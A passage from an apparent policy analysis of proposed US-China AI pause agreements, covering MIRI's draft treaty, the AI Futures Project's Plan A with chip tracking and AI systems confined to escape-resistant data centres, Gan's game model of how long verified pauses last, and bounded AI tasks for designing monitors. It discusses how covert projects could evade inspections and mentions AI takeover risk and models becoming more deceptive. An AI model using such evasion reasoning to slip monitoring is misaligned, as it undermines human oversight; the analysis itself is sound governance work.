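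The narrower wording allows more harmless research but leaves more cases open to dispute. For example, a technique that helps a model read medical scans might also improve a general-purpose model. Under the draft, the technical body would decide such cases and update the rules. That is probably unavoidable, but researchers would often not know in advance whether their work was legal.

**The agreement could slow safety research.** Safety researchers learn a lot from experiments on capable models, and more capable systems might help with their work. A ban on larger training runs would deny them both benefits. They might also avoid useful experiments that could improve a model's abilities as a side effect.

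The draft allows exceptions for safety evaluations and other approved work, some of which could use more than 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues also doubt that early human-level systems would be trustworthy enough to solve the safety problem, or able to solve it quickly. They think the extra time is worth more than the lost experiments. Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project, instead lets supervised developers continue. Which approach is better depends largely on how much of the safety problem researchers can solve with weaker models, and nobody has a good way to measure that.

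**A government could do the research in secret.** Scher and colleagues expect intelligence agencies to notice a project with many researchers and chips, but accept that a smaller effort, such as work on a different approach to AI, might need only a few people and ordinary computers. Today's approach has this problem too, since Barnett's figures show that many important innovations took no more hardware than the draft leaves unmonitored.

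The draft lets a government request an inspection of a suspicious site. Inspectors would get access within 24 hours of approval, and any one country could be inspected up to 20 times a year. But the Executive Council has to approve each inspection by consensus, so the United States or China could veto an inspection on its own territory, although doing so would look suspicious. In practice, each would rely heavily on its own spies and on informants from the other side.

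Secret research is less dangerous if the government doing it also lacks the hardware to use the results. It would still have to train a large model, on either hidden chips or monitored ones, and might get caught at that stage. This is a good reason to restrict both research and hardware, but the protection weakens as the secret methods get better.

**AI could replace the researchers.** Interviews and employment records are useful only while AI research requires skilled people. MIRI acknowledges that the ban would become harder to verify if AI systems that can do this research were widely available. Scher and colleagues therefore want the agreement to start before such systems exist. In August 2025, they judged that existing models did not obviously seem able to substantially advance the creation of superintelligence on their own.

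That judgement is now more than a year old, and no such agreement has started. MIRI cites OpenAI's plan to develop an automated AI researcher by March 2028, only a few months after the latest start date it imagined for the agreement. If developers released the weights of such a system before the agreement began, the current draft would let people keep using it. Someone with 16 unmonitored H100s could then run dozens of copies to look for better training methods, and inspectors would have no team of researchers to interview.

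## AI 2040's Plan A: more compute, slower algorithms and a planned end

The MIRI draft agreement would hold AI near its 2025 level, possibly for decades, by keeping training runs small and banning most research into better methods. Under Plan A, by contrast, supervised companies would build far more capable systems with far more chips, publish their research, and aim to finish by 2040.

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, released the plan on 9 July 2026. The plan's six authors include Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Thomas Larsen, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). *AI 2040* presents the plan as a year-by-year story because its authors think most AI policies look sound until somebody tries to describe in detail how they would work. They recommend the plan but do not expect governments to adopt it, and their predictions are about what would happen if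 governments did.

### The agreement and its timetable

In the AI Futures Project's story, the United States and China reach a deal in 2029, without which companies would build superintelligence in 2030.

| Years | What happens in the story |
|---|---|
| 2029 | The two governments agree, and large-scale AI research stops for about six months |
| 2030–2035 | Licensed companies train more capable systems under a ceiling that both governments raise together |
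| 2035–2040 | The ceiling stays at the level of top human experts while those systems work on AI safety |
| From 2040 | If the safety work has succeeded, development continues to superintelligence |

In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote a small part of the text, explains that the governments would take joint control of new chips at the factories and trace existing ones through sales records. They would then move nearly all the chips into licensed data centres that both sides can audit. He says the monitoring equipment would take one or two years to develop. Ansari cites five and a half to eight years for on-chip meters, although auditors inside a data centre could start with simpler tools.

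During the pause, huge numbers of expert-level AI systems, kept in data centres designed to stop them escaping, would work on alignment, the problem of making AI reliably do what people intend. Alexander gives three main reasons for finishing within a decade or two. First, arms control agreements tend to collapse, as New START did when Russia and the United States let it expire in 2026. Second, a hidden project might catch up. Third, chips and algorithms will keep improving until a university's hardware can train a dangerous system, at which point neither government in the agreement could trust the other's promises.

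*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of *AI 2040*, argues that the plan is only half a deal because it has no procedures for making decisions. This gap is serious because the two governments would have to agree each time they raised the plan's ceiling. Semafor's *View* compares the plan to a fairy tale in which world leaders put aside self-interest.

### Why the plan favours chips over algorithms

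Developers can make an AI system more capable by using more compute or by using compute more efficiently. If C is the compute and Q is the efficiency of the methods, the effective compute is

E = C × Q

A hidden project can improve by copying licensed developers' better methods (Q), but it gains nothing when those developers add chips (C).

The table shows three ways for licensed developers to raise effective compute 10,000-fold. For illustration, the developers start with 200 times as many chips as a hidden project, which never gets more chips.

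| Source of progress | Increase in compute | Increase in efficiency | Hidden project's gain | Licensed lead afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly algorithms | 10-fold | 1,000-fold | 1,000-fold | 2,000 to 1 |
| Both equally | 100-fold | 100-fold | 100-fold | 20,000 to 1 |
| Mostly compute | 1,000-fold | 10-fold | 10-fold | 200,000 to 1 |

If the danger begins at a fixed level of capability, how much the hidden project improves matters more than how far behind it is. Relying on more compute rather than better algorithms for progress keeps that improvement small.

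Plan A therefore asks regulators to make sure that most improvement comes from larger training runs. It would also require companies to publish their research, though not their models' weights, so that other governments and outside scientists could see how each system works. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* says the appeal is that people could find out which methods are frightening and stop using them.

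The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* compares full openness with three alternatives: publishing research with parts removed, keeping algorithms secret, and halting large-scale research. It accepts that full openness gives algorithms no protection from spies. Even so, some kinds of progress spread less easily than others. A new model design can be described in a paper, but a huge library of training exercises is harder to pass on, and a method that works only at large scale is of little use to a small project.

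Some algorithmic progress would continue under the plan. The AI Futures Project thinks it is probably impossible to solve alignment without finding better algorithms along the way.

### How far behind a hidden project would be

AI 2040 estimates that governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten. Its 80% interval for the share of AI compute that ends up in secret projects is 0.1% to 1.4%. One branch of the story follows a covert Chinese project with about 500,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.25% of the roughly 200 million that the AI Futures Project assumes will exist worldwide at the start of 2029. These figures are all forecasts for several years from now, and nobody has tested the tracking.

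A reader was puzzled that the covert project seems to need until about 2043 to match top human experts and until 2044 to reach superintelligence, since the open companies had been only about a year away in 2030. The AI Futures Project replied that compute drives progress and the covert project has very little of it, whereas about half of the 200 million chips had been going to AI research.

The lifetime formula gives a rough check on that answer. Suppose that, with the methods of 2029, superintelligence takes as much computation as those 100 million research chips could do in a year. Suppose also that the hidden project can train for a year and never gets new chips (h = 1). The table shows how long algorithmic progress would take to bring superintelligence within the project's reach.

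| Hidden share of world compute | H100-equivalents | g = 1.5 | g = 3 | g = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 200,000 | 15.3 years | 5.7 years | 2.7 years |
| 0.25% | 500,000 | 13.1 years | 4.8 years | 2.3 years |
| 1.4% | 2.8 million | 8.8 years | 3.3 years | 1.6 years |

A project with 500,000 chips would need a decade to reach superintelligence only if algorithms improved by no more than about 1.7 times a year. Published central estimates of recent progress start at about 3 times a year. AI 2040's own figure comes from a fuller model of AI progress, while the estimate here relies on a guess about how much computation superintelligence would take. On these assumptions, regulators who wanted a decade would have to slow algorithmic progress to well below its recent pace as well as track chips.

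The margin also applies only to superintelligence. 500,000 H100s running for a year at 30% of peak speed would supply about 4.7 × 10^27 FLOP, roughly nine times as much as the largest training runs of 2025 used. A project of that size could build very capable systems long before 2040, including ones that might help with a biological weapon.

But a project that large would be hard to hide. Sastry and colleagues' example of 25 megawatts for 20,000 chips implies more than 600 megawatts for 500,000. That is closer to the power use of a gaseous diffusion plant than a centrifuge hall, although newer chips would need less power for the same work. The AI Futures Project thinks other governments would very likely discover it, and expects to be very confident by 2040 that no such project exists. Its confidence depends partly on reliable lie detectors, which it gives about a two in three chance of being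 developed during the pause. *Additional research for Plan A*, a follow-up post, acknowledges that team members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain.

### How long compute would stay trackable

Astral Codex Ten gives two separate periods for Plan A, although people sometimes summarise the plan as assuming that governments can track compute for about ten years. A government that hid 1.5% of its compute from inspectors would need somewhat more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Dangerous training would take longer to become possible on academic-grade hardware, and the plan should be complete "before a few decades are up".

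For the second period, another Astral Codex Ten post, *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, cites Plan A's estimate that training one frontier model would take 5–10% of the world's phones and computers, linked together. Nobody could recruit that many in secret. If algorithms improved threefold a year, the share needed for the same model would fall to about 1% or less after two years and below 0.0002%, or two devices per million, after ten. If they improved 1.5-fold a year, the share would still be 0.09–0.17% after ten years. So this period, too, depends on how well regulators slow algorithmic progress.

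The 2040 date could also slip. According to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with Kokotajlo, Plan A would let the pause continue indefinitely if alignment remained unsolved. The hidden project would keep working during any extension. In the branch with 500,000 chips, a four-year extension would use up the whole margin unless inspectors had found the project by then. Kokotajlo predicts that people will not solve these problems in time.

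### Whether regulators can hold algorithms back

Having to publish research should weaken a company's incentive to do it, because rivals could use any better algorithm the company paid for. The AI Futures Project counts this as an advantage. But a company may still profit from using its discovery first, and researchers may prefer an employer that lets them publish. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement reports that Romeo Dean, one of the authors, found the point about researchers compelling when an interviewer raised it. Dean accepted that most of the slowdown in algorithms would have to come from regulation.

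Another reader doubts that regulators could manage it and imagines how they might fail. An Indian company publishes a vague paper about a dataset that makes its model more pleasant to use. Academics notice that the model also seems smarter, although standard tests do not show it. By the time the American regulator, which has 200 staff and many other complaints to handle, raises the matter with India, several companies have copied the method. Nothing terrible has happened, so nobody wants a diplomatic fight. Later there are signs that the method makes models more deceptive, and presidents have to negotiate its removal.

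The reader thinks such regulation could at best halve the speed of progress. If that means a year's improvement would take two years, a normal rate of 3 would fall to about 1.7, just slow enough to give the 500,000-chip project a ten-year wait. A normal rate of 10 would fall only to 3.2, giving a wait of about four and a half years. Plan A therefore needs either competent regulators or extraordinary ones, depending on which disputed estimate of g is right.

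An algorithmic improvement may look like ordinary product work, and regulators would have to understand it before deciding whether to allow it. Open publication helps because more people can examine the method, but it also lets people running a hidden project read about it as soon as regulators do.

### An algorithm that needs little compute

The most fundamental objection is that researchers may find a learning algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. A reader who raised this with the AI Futures Project quoted Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, as sharing the concern. Having much more licensed than hidden compute would then offer little protection, and Plan A would require the discoverer to publish the algorithm.

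The reader would restrict communication between researchers, as governments did with radar and nuclear weapons. Researchers would need security clearances, and China and the United States would each have officials working in the other's laboratories. The reader argues that AI advances because people give ideas away. For example, Google published the Transformer design, and OpenAI and Anthropic built their businesses on it.

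A response in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* says there have been few sudden improvements that work with far less compute than the leading models use. It adds that the risk would be more worrying if Plan A greatly increased the effort to find them. The plan might do that, because from 2035 it would have vast numbers of expert-level AI systems working on alignment, and some of what they learned would probably make AI more efficient. Regulators could direct these systems away from efficiency work only if they could recognise it.

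A participant in the discussion also argued that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale, which is close to the 88% in Gundlach and colleagues' study. This dependence offers weak protection against a new paradigm, because the study's figure describes how one line of designs improved between 2012 and 2023, and a different kind of algorithm may not follow the same pattern.

The case against secrecy is stronger. If American and Chinese officials worked in each other's laboratories, both governments would learn of an efficient algorithm as soon as somebody found it. Each could then run it on hidden chips. Secrecy would keep the algorithm from criminals and smaller states for a time, but not from the two parties best able to cheat. The AI Futures Project adds that restricting what researchers can say would make it harder for the public to judge whether AI systems are safe, but it is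 open to stricter rules if governments become willing to impose them.

Openness creates another problem even without a new paradigm. People could apply published techniques to open-weight models they have already downloaded, and auditors at licensed data centres would not see this work.

### What happens to the chips if the deal fails

By 2035 the licensed data centres would contain far more computing power than existed in 2029. If the agreement then collapsed, both countries could use all of it to race to superintelligence. In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson calls this stock of chips "dry tinder" and warns that the race would be much faster and more dangerous than it would have been without Plan A.

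How bad this is depends on how dangerous the alternative was. Davidson argues that if an uncontrolled race would cause human extinction with 99% probability anyway, running it 100 times faster can hardly make things worse. But he says that if a shortage of chips would have prevented a sudden acceleration, and the risk of extinction was only 10%, Plan A could create a danger that would not otherwise have existed.

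AI 2040 proposes mutually assured compute destruction, in which each side would put its data centres where the other could destroy them if the agreement broke down. American data centres might go to Mongolia, for example, within easy reach of Chinese bombs. The plan resembles Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, an earlier proposal in which states deter one another by threatening to sabotage AI projects.

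The threat has to remain credible for more than ten years. A government might hesitate to bomb machines that by then supported much of the world economy, or its rival might move some of the chips before leaving the agreement. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's authors, rates a breakdown of the deal as a bigger and more neglected risk than a covert project. Growth in compute keeps a hidden project behind, but it also makes a breakdown more dangerous. In the earlier illustration, computing power grows to 1,000 times its starting level if progress comes through compute, but only ten times if it comes through algorithms.

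### Plan A* and Plan S

Critics and sympathisers have suggested restraining compute more tightly, either alone or along with everything else.

| | Plan A | Plan A* | Plan S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed compute | Grows quickly | Governments restrict supply heavily | Frontier training stops |
| Algorithms | Regulators slow them | They continue, slowed by a shortage of chips | Frontier research stops |
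| Time its supporters hope to gain | About a decade | 15–30 years | More than 25 years |
| Chips available after a breakdown | Very many | Far fewer | Depends on whether chip production continues |

The participant who named Plan A* in the discussion with the AI Futures Project thinks the plan would gain 15 to 30 years in many possible futures. It would give officials something physical to control and leave much less compute that could fuel a sudden advance in AI. It would also give licensed developers a smaller lead over a hidden project and leave them fewer AI systems to work on safety.

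The estimate of 15 to 30 years depends on the chip shortage slowing algorithmic progress a great deal. Under the assumptions in the table of hidden shares, a project with 500,000 chips would take 15 years only if algorithms improved by no more than about 1.4 times a year, and 30 years only if they improved by less than 1.2 times. Barnett's doubts about compute caps also suggest that progress may not slow this much, but he looked at limits on individual experiments. A worldwide shortage would also reduce the number of experiments, so it might slow progress more than his figures suggest.

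Plan S would stop frontier development altogether. *A short summary of AI 2040* objects mainly that the pause would almost certainly collapse within a few years or decades, and that the longer it lasted, the more time a covert project would have. Since licensed developers would have stopped, even modest secret progress could bring a large advantage.

One supporter of a long halt proposes dismantling the chip industry as well. Governments would destroy many existing chips, the most advanced factories and the lithography machines those factories depend on. If the agreement later failed, rebuilding might take 10 to 20 years, which would leave time to negotiate another. China's attempt to build its own advanced lithography machine gives this guess some support. The attempt began in about 2019, according to another participant, and the government's target for working chips was 2028. A covert project's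 chips would also wear out, perhaps after about five years, and it could not buy replacements.

The AI Futures Project answered that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but was unsure. A secret project with 100,000 chips would have little advantage while there were many monitored data centres, but could have a large one if most of them had been destroyed, especially if it had spent ten years improving its algorithms. The supporter thinks there is an over 70% chance that spies would find such a project, and that governments frightened enough to dismantle their chip industries would be unlikely to start one.

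## Gan's model: how long a verified pause can last

Plan A and its rivals all depend on each government discovering cheating while it can still respond. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (November 2026), Texas A&M economist Li Gan calculates how much time governments have to respond, using Plan A as his main example. He concludes that this time shrinks throughout a pause even if nobody cheats, because both countries keep adding chips. In his worked case, the agreement stops being worthwhile after about 19 months.

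The lifetime formula and AI 2040's estimates are about a covert project with a small stock of hidden chips, whereas the cheater in Gan's model is a country that secretly restarts its national AI programme.

### The leader and the follower

Gan models a leader, which has the most capable AI, and a follower six months behind. He measures capability on a scale from 0, a system that automates machine learning engineering, to 1, a system that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed the leader would get from 0 to 1 in 18 months. The second half of the scale would take about three of those months, because better AI speeds up research. The follower starts at −0.058.

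The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, meaning that it picks up methods developed by the leader. Its progress per month is

dF_B/dt = a × e^(γt) × φ(F_B)/φ(0) + δ × (F − F_B)

F is the leader's capability, F_B is the follower's, and t is the time in months.

- a is the speed of the follower's own research at level 0 when the model starts, about 0.0016 points a month.
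- e^(γt) is the growth in research capacity. Compute doubles every six months, but Gan assumes that research needs four times the compute to go twice as fast, so this term doubles once a year.
- φ(F_B)/φ(0) is the help that researchers get from the AI they already have. It rises tenfold between 0 and 1.
- δ × (F − F_B) is diffusion. Each month it closes 10.6% of the remaining gap, and it stops if the follower overtakes.

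At the start, the follower gains about 0.0014 points a month from its own research and 0.0062 from diffusion, so diffusion supplies 81% of its progress.

If the leader halts, diffusion weakens as the gap closes, so the follower has to rely mostly on its own research toward the end. If that research continued at a constant speed, the follower would catch up in ln(1 + u)/δ months, where u is the ratio of diffusion to own research when the leader halts. Gan's figures put u at about 4.4, which gives roughly 16 months. Growing compute and slightly better AI shorten this to 12 months, still twice the follower's original lag.

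### Why the time to respond shrinks

In a mutual pause, both countries stop improving their AI's capabilities and continue safety research. The capability gap between them stays at 0.058, but their stocks of chips keep growing. A follower that cheats after one year has the same capability as when the pause began but twice the research capacity, and after two years it has four times as much. The longer it waits to cheat, the less time it then needs to catch up with the paused leader.

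Gan defines the response window as this catch-up time minus the time the leader needs to restart its programme. His worked example assumes an instant restart.

| Month of the pause in which the follower starts cheating | Response window | Detections per month needed to deter it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 months | 0.032 |
| 6 | 10.25 months | 0.037 |
| 12 | 8.61 months | 0.045 |
| 18 | 7.10 months | 0.054 |
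| 24 | 5.74 months | 0.067 |

An inspection system that takes ten months to detect cheating would be good enough at the start, but a year later the follower would overtake the leader before the system detected the cheating.

### When monitoring costs too much

The last column of the table comes from a simple game in which each government either pauses or secretly advances. Gan gives each outcome a value.

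| Outcome for one country | Value |
|---|---|
| It advances and the other does not respond | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It waits while the other advances | 0.6 |

Gan gets these values by assigning 1 to survival and 4 to strategic control. The two countries split control equally unless one breaks away. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Pausing subtracts 0.2 from a country's payoff, and developing AI subtracts 0.8. A mutual pause, for example, is worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5 to each country.

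Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing whatever the other does, so both race. Suppose that inspectors detect cheating at an average rate of m times a month, and that the window is w months long. The chance that they miss it throughout the window is e^(−mw). If they catch the cheat, the other country restarts and both end up in a race worth 1.0. Cheating doesn't pay as long as

3.2 × e^(−mw) + 1.0 × (1 − e^(−mw)) ≤ 2.5

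This requires m × w to be at least ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383, so halving the window doubles the monitoring needed.

Monitoring reduces each country's payoff by 27 × m. A mutual pause is worth only 1.5 more than a race, so neither country will accept m above 1.5/27, or about 0.056. Dividing 0.383 by that limit gives a critical window of 6.89 months, and the actual window falls below that in month 18.9. Inspectors could still deter cheating after that date, but both countries would rather race than accept the monitoring required. Even before then, the agreement isn't guaranteed, because both countries will race if each expects the other to.

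Monitoring in this model can also deter cheating without making it likely to fail. A 32% chance of catching a cheat in time is enough to make the gamble unattractive on average, but a government that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. If both countries paid the most they were willing to at the start, a cheating government would still succeed about half the time. Cutting its chance to 10% would take more than three times as much monitoring as either country would pay for.

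### What moves the date

| Change to the worked case | Last month in which the agreement is worth keeping |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The leader would get 55% of control in a race | 10.8 |
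| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never |

Safety research helps because it makes the pause more valuable. In the worked case, the follower's safety research is half as productive as the leader's. Raising it to the leader's level would cut the simulated chance of catastrophe during a 36-month pause from 2.3% to 1.6%, or about a third. Gan applies the same proportional cut to the game's 10%, which raises the value of cooperating and shortens the critical window to 5.44 months. This step is generous, because he chose the 10% himself and it has no connection with the 2.3%.

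A follower that had as much compute as the leader but was still six months behind would catch up in 4.4 months. No agreement could then start at the normal cost of monitoring. If monitoring cost half as much, the critical window would fall to 3.45 months and an agreement could start. By Gan's formula, however, it would last only about five months.

The follower's compute therefore matters a great deal. In the worked case, the follower's own research proceeds as if it had 1.7% of the leader's compute. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Comparing two sites doesn't show how much compute each country has, but if China had 7% of American research compute and used it equally well, Gan's results would put the date near month 8.

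### Measured against a five-year pause

Plan A's pause would last 60 months, more than three times as long as the agreement lasts in Gan's worked case. Halving the monitoring cost gives month 31.8 in Gan's model because his pause is scheduled for 36 months, and the game stops applying once the pause would end before a cheat could catch up. In a 60-month pause, the same equation with the halved cost gives about month 37. For the agreement to stay worthwhile until the end, monitoring would have to cost about a sixth of what Gan assumes. He also suggests restarting earlier, or requiring faster detection as the pause goes on.

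The comparison with Plan A is loose because Gan's pause begins at level 0 and Plan A's begins at level 1. After years of raising the ceiling together and publishing their research, the two countries might have no clear leader by 2035.

When the two sides are equal, any secret advance immediately puts the cheat ahead, and how long the agreement lasts depends on how large a lead would be decisive. Gan's agreement lasts until month 12.4 if 12 months of full-speed progress would be decisive, but never starts if six months would be enough. Openness would probably make cheating easier to spot, but it could also remove the lead that gives the other side time to react.

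### How far to trust the dates

Gan says that the values he puts on survival and control are not based on evidence, and his own checks show that his results depend heavily on the dangers he assumes. The simulation that produces the catch-up times uses an 80% chance of catastrophe from a race, twice the figure in the game. If he uses the simulation's risks throughout, restarting is so dangerous at first that the leader would rather let the follower cheat. The threat to restart becomes believable only after about six months of safety research, and the agreement is worth keeping only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. If he instead assumes a 25% risk from full-speed development, a pause gains so little that the agreement ends in month 0.1.

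Gan's deadline for the agreement also depends on what counts as "overtaking". In the simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day passes the frozen leader, but then slows down because it has nobody left to copy. The leader restarts on schedule after 36 months and still reaches level 1 first, in month 39.6. The deadline therefore holds only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, perhaps because the follower could use it to weaken its rival. If all that matters is who reaches level 1 first, cheating gives the follower no decisive advantage.

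The benefits of the pause are uncertain too. A 24-month pause lowers the simulated chance of catastrophe to 7% if the first country to reach level 1 can make the other's AI safe, but the chance is 79% if the other country's programme runs to completion with its own risks.

Several of Gan's main inputs come from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals for American regulation. It puts China's lag at four to eight months and its catch-up time at about a year. It also supplies the 18 months of full-speed development and a 75% risk of AI takeover, illustrative figures offered after about a week's work on the proposals. Gan's results therefore can't independently confirm the organisation's view of how fast AI will develop. Doubling the 18 months to 36 moves the date only to month 19.1.

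The paper is new and has a single author. Gan used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra, write the simulations and edit the draft, and says he checked all the output himself. He leaves out false alarms and the security risk each side takes by letting a rival inspect its data centres, both of which could make agreement harder. He also leaves out repeated renewals, which could make it easier because each side would have more future cooperation to lose.

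A follower will need less and less time to catch up if it can draw on a growing stock of chips while the leader's capability stays frozen. That trend is more reliable than any date the model gives.

### Chip growth and a second clock

Gan's doubling time of six months, a fourfold increase each year, is faster than the recent growth of AI compute worldwide. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about that fast in 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the latest yearly growth in compute capacity at 2.6-fold, a doubling roughly every nine months. At that rate, with the initial catch-up time still at 12 months, a rough calculation with Gan's equation has the agreement ending after a little over two years instead of in month 18.9.

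Governments could make the agreement last even longer by capping chip production. If compute doubled once a year, the agreement would last a little under three years. If compute stopped growing, the response window would stay the same length. Plan A's joint control of new chips would make such a cap possible, but the plan lets the supply grow quickly, partly to keep small covert projects far behind.

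That growth becomes a disadvantage if one of the two governments cheats and can use the chips in its own data centres. In Gan's model, the "dry tinder" that worried Forethought also makes the pause more likely to collapse, because it leaves each side less time to respond to cheating. Plan A's threat to destroy the other side's data centres might deter cheating more cheaply than inspections alone, but Gan's model doesn't include that option.

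Gan's equation leaves out any improvement in algorithms during the pause, but a cap on chips would not stop them from improving. The AI Futures Project expects that people would keep making models cheaper to run even if companies had to stop frontier training. According to Epoch AI, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while compute grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of compute did almost 1.8 times as much work.

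Suppose methods improve threefold a year, the lowest of the central estimates of algorithmic progress, and a cheat can use them as if they were extra chips. Together with fourfold yearly growth in compute, this would double the cheat's effective compute about every 3.3 months. In Gan's case with a three-month doubling, the agreement ends at month 10.9. If governments froze the number of chips but methods kept improving threefold a year, effective compute would still double every seven and a half months, and the agreement would last only a few months longer than in Gan's worked case. If methods improved tenfold a year, it would end sooner than in the worked case, even with no new chips.

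Better algorithms would also make secret training runs smaller, perhaps small enough to reach what *Is a pause enforceable?* (Otto and Koopmanschap 2026) calls a breakdown point for enforcement. In Gan's model, a given amount of spending always buys the same detection rate m. But if the runs shrank, inspectors would have to spend more each year just to keep m constant, and the shrinking window would require them to raise it.

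## Whether bounded AI tasks can supply an endpoint

As hidden training runs get smaller, inspectors need better tools to keep finding them, and AI could help design those tools. A government might give an early, fairly capable system one defined job, such as designing a tamper-proof monitor, and switch the system off once the job was done. If the result were good enough, monitoring might last until something made it unnecessary.

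### One job, then stop

In *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI*, Yudkowsky (2016) describes an AI that carries out short-term goals chosen by its users. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most kinds of mental work.) He contrasts it with a "sovereign", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for an AI that makes long-term plans and acts on its own. The test case is an AI that can paint all cars pink without then filling the reachable universe with pink cars.

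A bounded task has a point at which more effort adds nothing, which should make the AI safer. Users can answer the AI's questions as it works, and they only have to explain what counts as doing the task without bad side effects, not everything people value. Yudkowsky still expects such an AI to be extremely hard to build. He also warns that an AI that takes orders will remain a temptation to whoever gives them, so someone has to be willing to switch it off.

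The job Yudkowsky cared about most was a "pivotal act", which changes humanity's long-term prospects, for example by preventing anyone from building a catastrophic AI. *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* says that people picked up the term from context around 2021 and use it too loosely. Yudkowsky compares AI development to dealing from a pack in which the aces are superintelligences, some good and some disastrous. A card that stops the deal changes the game in a way that one slowing it by 1% does not. By this standard, better inspections are useful but are not a pivotal act.

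Yudkowsky's usual example of a pivotal act, one that would stop every other developer from building a dangerous AI, is to burn all the world's GPUs. *AGI Ruin* argues that no AI is both strong enough to carry out such an act and weak enough to be harmless. Critch (2022), in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, quotes this argument and agrees, but concludes that no single laboratory should attempt one. He argues that the attempt would frighten the laboratory's rivals into racing to build such an AI first. The laboratory would also have to hire people willing to violate property rights and national borders, and its own chief executive might worry about what they would do next.

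Critch prefers a "pivotal process", in which several states and companies each make part of the change. He imagines much better internet security and a network of devices that could disable computers running rogue AI with an electromagnetic pulse. Yudkowsky replied that the proposal sounds less scary only because it is vague. He asked who would run the devices, how they would monitor every computer, and what would happen to countries that refused. These are fair questions about that example, but they are weaker objections to a chip register, which each government could start at home and extend by agreement. Somebody would eventually have to enforce the register too.

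Removing the competition might not add much time anyway. *Shutting down all competing AI projects* points out that an AI's designers may face pressure from within their own project to hurry. In a monitored pause, similar pressure could come from officials and companies that want to use the chips they have kept buying.

### Jobs that would help inspectors

The most obvious task for an AI is designing tamper-resistant monitors. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), writing up an 80,000 Hours podcast interview with Daniel Kokotajlo about Plan A, list equipment that engineers could start work on now: verification devices, kits that restrict existing chips to inference, and auditing tools that protect privacy. They estimate that the hardware would initially cost under $10 billion and add perhaps 0.1–1% to the price of each new data centre. Money is therefore a smaller obstacle than design time and trust.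 An AI could shorten the design stage, but factories would still have to make the devices, and each government would want to check a rival's design for hidden weaknesses.

A second job is to analyse inspection data. An AI could compare a site's power use, network traffic and chip records with satellite images to look for work the owner had not declared. It could do this for thousands of sites, which human inspectors could not.

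The third job, proving that verification software does what its designers claim, may be the safest. Yudkowsky once considered an AI that could only produce mathematical proofs of statements chosen in advance. A simple program would check each proof, so nobody would have to trust the AI. He could see no obvious way to save the world with such a system, but it would suit two governments that distrust each other. They could agree on a statement to prove, such as "this meter reports the total FLOP and nothing else", and each check the proof with its own program.

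A proof about software holds only if the hardware behaves as expected, which an attacker may be able to prevent. In an attack called Rowhammer, for example, a program reads the same parts of memory so often that it changes data stored nearby. A commenter on Critch's post argued that engineers can still build machines that are effectively impossible to hack. Such a machine would have code that nobody could alter, run no outside programs, and use several separate computers that compare results. Another commenter replied that a system for detecting rogue AI would need complex inputs and frequent updates, which an attacker could exploit. So a device that only counts operations might be secure even if one that can recognise suspicious work is not.

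### Why one gain may not be enough

The case against relying on a bounded task has four steps:

1. The compute needed for a dangerous capability keeps falling.
2. A bounded task improves detection once, by a fixed factor.
3. Governments can make monitoring only so intrusive, so inspectors can't keep watching smaller and smaller sites.
4. The task therefore delays the failure of the regime, which still needs an endpoint.

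If inspectors can find sites R times smaller, and the largest hidden run shrinks in proportion, the regime lasts an extra ln(R)/ln(gh) years under the lifetime formula. The table uses R = 100, and its middle column assumes the cheater gets no new or faster chips (h = 1).

| Algorithmic progress per year (g) | Time gained if hidden runs shrink 100-fold | Time gained if the cheat splits its chips among 100 sites |
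|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.2 years | 10 months |
| 6 | 2.6 years | 6 months |
| 16 | 1.7 years | 4 months |
| 60 | 1.1 years | 3 months |

"Finding smaller sites" in the last column needs careful reading, because a cheat might keep all its chips and divide them among 100 sites, each just too small to find. If the efficiency losses Epoch AI reports for distributed training continue on the same trend, this would make the chips only about 2.5 times less effective, though it would also give informants 100 sites to notice. A tool that finds missing chips, wherever they are, would be more valuable than one that finds small buildings.

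### Whether costs must keep falling

The compute needed to train a dangerous system can't fall forever, since no training run can take zero FLOP. But there is no good estimate of the minimum, and whether it helps depends on how high it is. Under the MIRI draft agreement, an unmonitored cluster could do 10^24 FLOP in two years, so a minimum below that would not rule out training a dangerous system in secret. If better detection reduced the largest hidden run to 10^22 FLOP, any minimum above 10^22 would be enough, and that single improvement could solve the problem of hidden training permanently.

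Research restrictions could also slow the fall in required compute. If algorithms improved only 1.5-fold a year, a hundredfold gain in detection would add 11 years, and at 1.1-fold a year it would add 48. A bounded task is therefore worth much more if the agreement limits research.

The two measures are in some tension. An AI skilled enough at engineering to design secure chips could probably also help design better training methods, and an agreement would have to prevent people from using it for that. Training it might also take more compute than the agreement allowed. Existing models would be the easiest to justify using.

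### Repeated tasks and lasting results

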